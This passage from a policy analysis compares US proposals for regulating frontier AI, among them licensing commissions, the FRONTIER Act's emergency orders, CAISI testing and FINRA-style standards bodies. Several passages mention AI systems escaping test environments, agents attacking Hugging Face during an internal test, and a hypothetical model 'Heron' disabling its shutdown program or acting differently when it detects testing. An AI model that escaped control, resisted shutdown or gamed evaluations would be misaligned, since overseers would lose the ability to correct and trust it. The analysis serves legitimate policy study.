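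The department could inspect models and order companies to disconnect, alter or disable them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It also reports that people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

But this would be a cabinet department with an expert advisory board, so it would not be independent, because presidents have always been able to dismiss cabinet secretaries. If the bill became law in 2027, a secretary chosen by Trump would decide which models to approve. A president hostile to a new agency could normally cripple it by leaving it empty, but during the pause an empty department would keep the industry shut down. He would therefore have a reason to staff it quickly with allies who would write lenient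 rules.

The bill is unlikely to pass, although staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Even Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". The bill never left committee and lapses on January 3. Sanders intends to revive it in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

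Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, has built on the Sanders–Casar bill in a framework for getting AI "Under Control". Crowell & Moring report that he would also create an independent safety agency, require companies to report breaches, and ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. They give no threshold at which the agency's powers would begin and do not explain what would make it independent. Engineers already use AI to write much of the code for its successors, so legislators would have to specify how much human direction makes that acceptable under the ban.

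ControlAI, a campaign group that opposes developing superintelligence, comes closest to describing an independent regulatory commission. It wrote its plan before the Supreme Court's ruling, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. The plan would move the institute out of the Commerce Department and put it under commissioners who serve staggered terms. Neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Fees from the companies could pay for it. In a footnote, ControlAI accepts that Congress might leave the institute at Commerce or move it to another department, but advises against Defense and the intelligence agencies because the law limits their dealings with Americans.

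Besides the training licence, the plan includes one licence for people who build applications on an approved model and another for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. That threshold is surprisingly low, since about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would reach it at the precision common in training. A centre of that size would need more than three years at full speed to complete 10^25 operations. The rule would burden many operators who could not train a frontier model on their own, although it would make it harder to split a large training run among small centres.

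Under ControlAI's plan, commissioners would lead the agency, but a separate AI Security Board of experts would set the thresholds and could order shutdowns. The plan does not explain who would prevail if the two disagreed. It also mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" without naming any. One of its prohibitions would forbid AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made". A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, so ControlAI presumably meant to forbid systems unless such a case can be made.

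In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a licensing regime run by an "independent oversight body". Their one-page framework covered developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have had to test models before deployment and report harmful incidents, and the body could have audited them. The senators did not define "sophisticated" or say how many members the body would have, who would choose them or on what grounds it could refuse a licence. Their 2025 bill would instead put an evaluation programme in an existing department, the Energy Department, and fine developers at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

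### What remains of independence

Older commissions owed much of their independence to removal protection. The Supreme Court upheld it for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the agency's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the president's. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners anyway. The National Law Review reports that his letters described their service as "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities" and did not allege neglect or misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and lost her case in June 2026.

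The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The Court declined to define executive power fully, but as the Congressional Research Service explains, it held that an agency exercises that power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. An AI regulator would surely be exercising it if it refused a company a licence to train a model.

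The Federal Reserve is the exception, and Verma and colleagues want an AI agency with the same insulation. The Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an agency founded in 2027 would not have. The ruling was also narrow. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, notes that the Court based it on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

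The White House had already tightened its control by other means. An executive order of February 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, required independent agencies, including the NRC, to send significant draft rules to the White House for review. It also let the White House budget office adjust the agencies' spending. A second order, in May, told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects that the NRC also had to consult the Defense and Energy Departments on radiation limits, although both have an interest in getting reactors built quickly to power AI. The orders did remove much of the independence the NRC had, but the institute, which is critical of the AI industry, overstates how much that was. Presidents had always chosen the NRC's commissioners, and the companies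 it regulates funded most of its budget.

Congress can still give commissioners fixed terms, but a five-year term is now only a maximum, because the president can remove a member before it ends. The case did not address limits on party membership. These limits stop a president from filling every seat with his own supporters, but he can still dismiss the other members. After the dismissals of March 2025, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans. Fee funding also remains lawful. It offers some protection against a Congress that wants to deprive the agency of money, but very little against a president whose budget office controls the spending.

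The Congressional Research Service points to two devices that would survive. Congress could require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority that includes at least one vote from the minority party. At most agencies, a president who wanted less regulation could use either rule to stop the agency from acting by dismissing the opposition's members. But if companies needed a license from the commission to release a frontier model, the loss of a quorum would halt every release. The president would then have a strong reason to keep the opposition's members, or to replace them with people a Democratic Senate would confirm.

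This is probably the best protection still available, but it would let a Senate majority halt releases by refusing to confirm any commissioners. A commission without a quorum also could not respond to an emergency, so the law would have to let one official issue short emergency orders. WLRN reports that the FRONTIER Act would similarly let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work in the face of what the bill calls "imminent catastrophic risk".

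Reporting duties also survive, since the Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies work. Congress could require the commission to publish its test results and its reasons for each licence, and to disclose any contact from the White House about a pending application, though a president might resist that last requirement. A commissioner who approved a dangerous model under pressure would then have to do so publicly and defend the reasons in court.

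Congress could also separate testing from licensing. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that Congress may create "independent agencies to assist it with its functions". A testing office that answered to Congress could publish its findings without the president's consent. It could not refuse a licence, but a report that a model had failed would make it harder for the regulator to approve the release.

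### The nuclear comparison

Advocates of licensing often point to nuclear power, where no company may build or run a reactor without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Much of a reactor's danger is measurable. Instruments record temperature, pressure and radiation, and the NRC limits the dose a member of the public may receive from a licensed plant to one millisievert a year, about a third of what an average American gets from natural sources. Engineers can also estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of the parts. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and all its backup generators then fail one time in a thousand, that sequence should happen about once in 20,000 years of operation. Engineers add up many such sequences and compare the total with the NRC's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core, which is one in 10,000 per year.

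Nobody can do the same for Heron, because it has no list of parts with known failure rates, and 200 clean runs are very little evidence of what it will do in millions of unfamiliar situations. Unlike a pump, it might also behave differently if it detected that it was being tested. An AI regulator could find out that a model had failed a test, but it could not yet credibly estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

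The government licensed nuclear reactors long before it had estimates of the probability of accidents, so the lack of such estimates for AI weakens the case for licensing less than it might seem. The first full study of reactor accident probabilities came out in 1975, when more than 50 American reactors were already running. Until then, regulators relied on thick containment buildings, duplicate safety systems and distance from cities. An AI regulator could begin in a similar way, by checking whether test environments are sealed, who can copy a model, and whether the shutdown procedure works in a drill. MeriTalk reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached the internet from testing environments in the incidents that came to light in 2026, so even these simple checks would have addressed a real weakness. They would do much less about a model that deceived its operators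 after release.

Critics, including Trump in his order of May 2025, say that nuclear licensing stifled the industry. According to the order, companies completed 133 reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

The timing is consistent with the charge that regulation caused the decline, but there were other causes. Growth in demand for electricity slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled dozens of orders. At Vogtle, the NRC took about four years to approve the new reactors, but building the first one took another eleven, and the cost of the project more than doubled. NuScale, which designs small reactors, won NRC certification in January 2023 but lost its first project that November because the price had risen and too few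 utilities had signed up. Regulation did add to costs, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when new requirements forced companies to alter plants they were already building, but it is hard to say how much of the decline this explains.

A review as long as Vogtle's four years would be a problem for AI even if the NRC was not to blame for the nuclear industry's decline. A reactor can run for 60 years or more, so a long review takes up a small part of its life. A frontier model may lead for only a few months, so even the 18-month review that Trump's order allows would outlast its lead. A workable system would have to license the company and its facilities once, as the charter in the Sanders–Casar bill might, and then examine each new model quickly. ControlAI would go further for applications, automatically approving those "substantially similar" to ones already licensed.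 Doing the same for models would save the most time, but the regulator would first need a reliable way to tell whether a new model was more dangerous than the last.

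## Giving the work to existing departments

CAISI, a small testing centre inside NIST, already examines new AI models before release to try to judge whether they are more dangerous than the last ones, but only when their developers agree. Several bills would give CAISI, or another part of an existing department, the power to require these tests. A department could start sooner than a new commission because it already has offices, lawyers and staff with security clearances. A cabinet secretary would oversee the work, so it would not be independent of the president.

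### What CAISI can do now

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, in November 2023, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. Congress did not establish the institute by law and still has not formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. After Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the Commerce Department kept the institute going under NIST's general authority to develop measurements and standards. Lutnick renamed it that June without a vote in Congress, and he could probably close it the same way.

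CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, and the centre now works with Google DeepMind as well, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The developer gives the testers access to a model, and they set it tasks in fields such as biology and hacking, compare its results with those of earlier models, and may try to get round its safeguards. They send their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them.

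Before OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, for example, the institute and its British counterpart tested the model on 40 public cybersecurity exercises. It solved 45% of them, while the best earlier model they used for comparison solved 35%. The results are decent evidence that o1 was better at this kind of hacking than its predecessors, but much weaker evidence of what it could do for a skilled criminal who had months to work. The testers cautioned that they had limited time and resources, and OpenAI could have released the model regardless of their findings.

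CAISI needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on the most secure one were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. But it cannot demand an unreleased model, see a company's training records, delay a release or fine anyone. After the attack on Hugging Face, it had no power to make OpenAI hand over the agents' logs.

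### The June order, and a suspension ten days later

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and asks developers to give the government early access to frontier models for up to 30 days. Participation is voluntary, as Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) noted in their Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also disclaims any power to license models. A company can therefore refuse the review, or accept it and release the model even if the testers find a serious flaw.

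The administration had other means of stopping a model. On June 12 Anthropic cut off access to two of its models, citing restrictions under American export controls. Reuters called them the company's most advanced models in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an article carried by CNA. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and the models came back the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the suspension was due to danger from the models and how much to a quarrel with the company.

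Export controls let the government decide which foreigners may receive a technology. They are poorly suited to AI safety work but very powerful. The 2018 law behind most controls on commercial products exempts decisions made under it from the usual public comment and from most court review. This allowed an administration that had just disclaimed any licensing power to keep two models off the market for nearly three weeks, without the hearing or published reasons that a licensing agency would normally have to provide. This is a single case, and it concerned models already in use, but any company planning a release now has to consider that the same could happen to it.

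The accord that Trump signed in September relies on auditors, gives officials no new power, and sets no penalty for a company that skips its audits. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers with a false promise, but it would have to show that the promise was likely to affect their choices. Trump, who negotiated the accord, can also now dismiss the commissioners. The Super Intelligence Force cannot give orders either, though it could endorse any of the bills now before Congress.

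### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released their first plan, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model would have had to publish a plan for managing severe risks, report serious incidents, and hire licensed private auditors every six months. CAISI would have overseen these requirements, and violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, but CAISI's own guidelines would have remained voluntary. Lieu and the other co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

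A single bill on so many subjects might have gone to eight committees, so the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. In July, the Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it, which deal largely with research. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte still hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. On September 16, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, but a month later Congress was away campaigning.

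The old draft's safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, the most detailed bill of its kind. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering companies' safety plans, the licensing of private auditors, and which changes to a model or plan count as significant. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, and the only money it provides is a fee to cover the cost of a register of developers. If Congress passed it without the rest of the draft, the under secretary would have to borrow staff and seek an appropriation.

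A company's duties would depend on its size as well as its models. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it by the day of release and tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include the theft of a model, a loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A company that, over three years, had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI would also need a published safety plan, an annual audit and an entry in the register. It would have to report every three months on the risks of models it uses internally. The largest companies, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed auditor.

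The spending test improves on the June draft because it can cover a company that trains heavily but sells little. A company with no sales would still be exempt from the safety plan and the audit, however much it spent.

A more serious weakness is that the under secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers regularly find ways to get the same performance from less computation. Heron, the imaginary model in the licensing example, took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and would be covered. A rival model that matched Heron a year later with half as many operations would be just as dangerous, but the act would not apply to it. The sponsors presumably ruled out lowering the threshold to spare small companies, but the revenue and spending tests already exempt those companies from the heavier duties.

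The act also does not require anyone to approve a release. Aldine, Heron's developer, would publish its test results, including the runs in which Heron disabled the program meant to stop it, but could black out details that revealed trade secrets or how its safeguards work. It could start selling Heron the same day. *Congress moves at tech pace* compares the act with the June draft and says the act is still "a visibility bill at heart", but with strong enforcement added.

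### How an emergency order would work

The commerce secretary would have the power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model escaping control, giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without real human oversight.

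The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A foreseeable risk of disaster is arguably present as soon as anyone can foresee it, so a determined secretary could suspend any dangerous model. But a reluctant secretary could insist on waiting until the disaster itself was close, and then the power might never be used in time. The sponsors should say which reading they intend.

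Suppose the secretary orders Aldine on March 1 to suspend Heron. He must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too pressing. He needs only a preliminary judgment to issue this provisional order, which expires after 45 days, on April 15. Aldine has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it waits until then, the secretary has until April 10 to hold the hearing and decide. If he rules against Aldine, he has five days to issue a final order, this time with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it as often as he likes if he makes a new finding each time.

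Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If he let the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, a court might never decide whether he had been right. But he could not repeat the order on the same facts, and he would have to send Congress a copy within three days. After a final order, Aldine could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

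Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also apply to modified copies of Heron and to later models that Aldine trained largely on Heron's output, so the company could not escape it by changing the model slightly and renaming it.

The act would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. If the law had existed in June, Anthropic might have used it to challenge the suspension of its models. But an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from China, could still use export controls.

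Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October with its own version of the clause. CNA reports that the draft defines danger similarly, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Going to a judge first could still be quick, because courts can issue temporary orders within hours, and it would protect companies from a secretary acting out of spite. But a judge with no technical staff would have to decide, perhaps overnight, whether a model was about to get out of control. The FRONTIER Act's order of events is better for a real emergency, as long as Congress closes the gap in court review.

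Much would then depend on the commerce secretary, who would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice. The Commerce Department also promotes American exports and licenses the sale of AI chips abroad, so the same office would be responsible for helping the industry and for shutting down its most valuable products. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a company that investigators suspected of smuggling chips. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure.

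### Homeland Security, Energy and the NSA

Other sponsors would choose a different department. The table compares the four plans with the most definite terms.

| Plan | Who acts | What triggers action | Time limits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | A company with over $500 million in annual revenue has trained a frontier model | Audit every six months; duties expire after three years | Up to $1 million a day per violation |
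| FRONTIER Act (emergency orders) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10^26 operations | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Up to $10 million a day per violation; up to ten years in prison |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | A serious incident involving a system that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | Company reports within 15 days | Up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
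| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Planned release of a model above 10^26 operations | Testing programme starts within 90 days of enactment | At least $1 million a day |

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would also let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The bill comes from Ted Lieu, who sponsored the lapsed commission bill, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu wants it passed before January. In November, House Democrats chose him as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post.

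He and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill would probably not have covered that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it covers development and internal use. To cover such attacks, Lieu and Moran would have to include unreleased models, which fail the bill's revenue test because they earn no revenue. They would also have to remove the testing exemption for cases where a model reaches someone else's computers.

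Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would come closest to compulsory pre-deployment evaluation. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models above the threshold would have to submit them to an Energy Department programme before putting them on the market. The deadline and the fine in the table come from Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill sets no score that a model must reach, so a developer that had cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly. The senators' aim was to collect evidence. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence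 could destroy humanity, welcomes the inclusion of nationalization among the options to be considered for managing it in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

That plan would be somewhat like an advisory commission's, except that the people writing it would have tested the models themselves. The bill has not advanced since September 2025, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

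The Energy Department's best qualification is its nuclear knowledge. An evaluator who asks a model how to build a warhead has to know whether the answer is correct, and the correct answer is classified. In July, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, proposed a narrower bill on this basis. Their ATOMIC Act would have the national laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks, according to Jacobs's office in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Neither CAISI nor a private auditor could easily do that work alone. That knowledge is a weaker reason for giving the department the rest of the evaluation work, since much of what evaluators need to know about biology, software or a model's honesty has little to do with nuclear weapons.

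The American AI Security Act would give the review to the National Security Agency (NSA), which would have 30 days and could take 30 more. The NSA probably has more people who can judge a model's hacking skills than any other agency. But it works in secret, so outsiders could not check a favourable verdict, and it has no obvious expertise in biological weapons. Companies would dislike waiting 60 days, but the delay would be tolerable for a model that stays ahead of its competitors for about four months.

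### The November revisions

Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act for the new Congress and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her revision would require companies to report more kinds of safety incident. It would also add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement (AI designing better AI), which El-Sayed would ban. She published a summary on November 19 but had not released the bill text by November 26. The original bill had already drawn criticism from people who wanted stronger rules, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

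On the same day, Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released an outline of a Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that it would also create "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", meaning those that "pose a serious and immediate danger". In their announcement, the three did not define such a danger more precisely, name the department that would hold the power or say how long an order could last. The FRONTIER Act is most specific on these points, and the two can't be compared until the SAFE AI bill itself is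 available. Beyer said they were still taking advice from experts and the committees concerned.

Both November plans take a different approach to preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought this clause made it do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This restriction covers fewer subjects than the June draft's, but it has no expiry date. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The clause on incident reports covers any AI model,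 including those below the federal threshold, so states could not require reports for models the act leaves out. Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and the SAFE AI Act would likewise let states go further. That arrangement is safer while federal rules are untested, although companies would still face different requirements in different states. In December 2025 the president tried to restrain the states without Congress by ordering the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from those with AI laws it considered onerous, but the effort has stalled in the courts.

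A bill without strong preemption would lose much of its appeal to Republicans and the industry, and Democrats will still need some Republican votes in the Senate. Some Republican senators are interested in a safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators from both parties might introduce one within days. According to The News, by mid-October John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

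Anthropic's position has also changed. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation under which independent testers would examine models and the government could block unsafe ones. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. His outline goes well beyond the draft the company circulated six weeks earlier, which let the government act only against an imminent catastrophe.

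### Making CAISI's evaluation compulsory

OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would make CAISI's voluntary evaluations mandatory for the most capable models, without creating a new agency. The plan also includes comparable transparency reports from the companies, third-party audits, and a "procurement gate", a set of conditions that a developer must meet before it can sell to the government.

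The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the plan lists its obligations as if they could be met in any order. The most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that nobody has yet developed. If Congress made the tests compulsory first, CAISI would have to either improvise a standard or approve models based on tests it did not trust. The objection applies equally to the Energy Department's programme and the NSA's review. It is a good reason to fund the methods now but a weak reason to wait, since CAISI's existing tests can at least show that a model has become much better at hacking.

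Staff would be the other limit. If six companies each released four frontier models a year and each evaluation took 30 days, CAISI would be running about two evaluations at any time. If the law also required a new test for every important update, and each company issued one a month, the number would rise to about eight. The work would also be uneven, because rivals often release models within days of one another.

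Congress would therefore have to decide what happens if the testers miss a deadline. If the company could then release its model, the evaluation would be compulsory only when CAISI had enough staff to finish on time, and an administration that disliked the law could weaken it by leaving posts empty. If the company had to wait, understaffing would delay releases across the industry, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby for the centre's budget.

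## Industry-funded standards bodies and licensed private auditors

In a third design, AI companies would pay private bodies to do the checking, and a government agency would supervise. This would not depend on Congress paying for more staff at CAISI. A single industry-funded body could write the standards and run the tests, much as a private regulator already does for American stockbrokers. Alternatively, the government could license competing auditors and require the largest developers to hire one.

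### How stockbrokers pay for their own regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets, supervises FINRA. FINRA is a private non-profit company with more than 3,000 member firms. Federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one.

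FINRA's members pay fees that depend mainly on their revenue, how many brokers they employ and how much they trade. In return, FINRA licenses individual brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). FINRA sends proposed rules to the SEC, which takes public comments and decides whether to approve them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules.

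FINRA examines the riskiest firms every year and the safest about every four years, reviewing their accounts, emails and customer records. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed, and ordered the company to pay customers about $12.6 million. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

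The government therefore keeps final authority, and the courts may require this. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market on its own would be open to the same challenge.

### Hassabis's standards body

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The board of this Standards Body would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would have to attract first-rate specialists and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. It would work with federal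 agencies and the national laboratories on tests that concern national security.

Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure what a model could do in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, at first in consultation with the developers. Later they would write secret tests, so that companies could not tune their models to pass. Once the procedure had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States, regardless of where it was developed.

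Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, which the body would keep up to date. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, this definition would cover dangerous models that took little computation to train. But someone would have to run the benchmarks to find out whether the rules applied to a model, and a developer could escape the rules by making its model score badly.

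The body would differ from FINRA during its voluntary stage, since brokers have to join FINRA. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, and making them compulsory would almost certainly take an act of Congress. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Congress would probably have to exempt this from antitrust law, because competitors who agree to hold back their products normally risk prosecution.

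A review that starts 30 days before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during internal testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wanted the agency to have the power, from its first day, to block a release. Hassabis thought the body he proposed could start sooner. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted it to be running "before year-end", and described what he was hearing from the administration as "very positive".

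### The Bessent plan and how it stalled

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, a new independent regulator would vet AI models and report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms would both have a say in its safety standards. The Wall Street firms feared AI-assisted attacks on their systems. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was considering the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

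Much of the proposal was undecided, including which tests the regulator would run and who would fund it. The SEC's role was also unclear. Its expertise is in protecting investors, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public. Reporting to the SEC also wouldn't give the regulator much independence from the White House, since the president can now probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will.

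The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for developers of the most advanced models, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An order could have set up such a body but probably could not have forced companies to join.

A September Wall Street Journal story, carried by the Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk each told Trump they objected to an industry-funded regulator. They worried about who would sit on it and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to create it. Musk had praised Hassabis's recommendations in July, so his opposition was a change of position, or at least of emphasis.

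All three men had commercial reasons to prefer light regulation, but their worry was reasonable. No single broker can dominate an association of more than 3,000 firms, whereas in a body with perhaps six members, the three biggest contributors could favour tests their own models would pass easily. Bessent himself later told a House committee that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

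The accord Trump signed on September 29 kept the private auditors but not the regulator. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, outside auditors check both, and a committee of independent directors reviews the results and enforces repairs. In December the White House said the companies would hire their outside auditors by the end of the year and the oversight committee would meet by January 31, 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). No agency licenses these auditors, and their findings will lead to changes only if the company's own directors act on them.

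The plan could still return. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's Super Intelligence Force, supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. He has cited the SEC's approach to managing risk as a model for AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. His group should report in early 2027.

### Conditions for a body that outsiders could trust

While the Bessent plan was still under consideration, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, setting out how they would design such a body. Vinh Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST.

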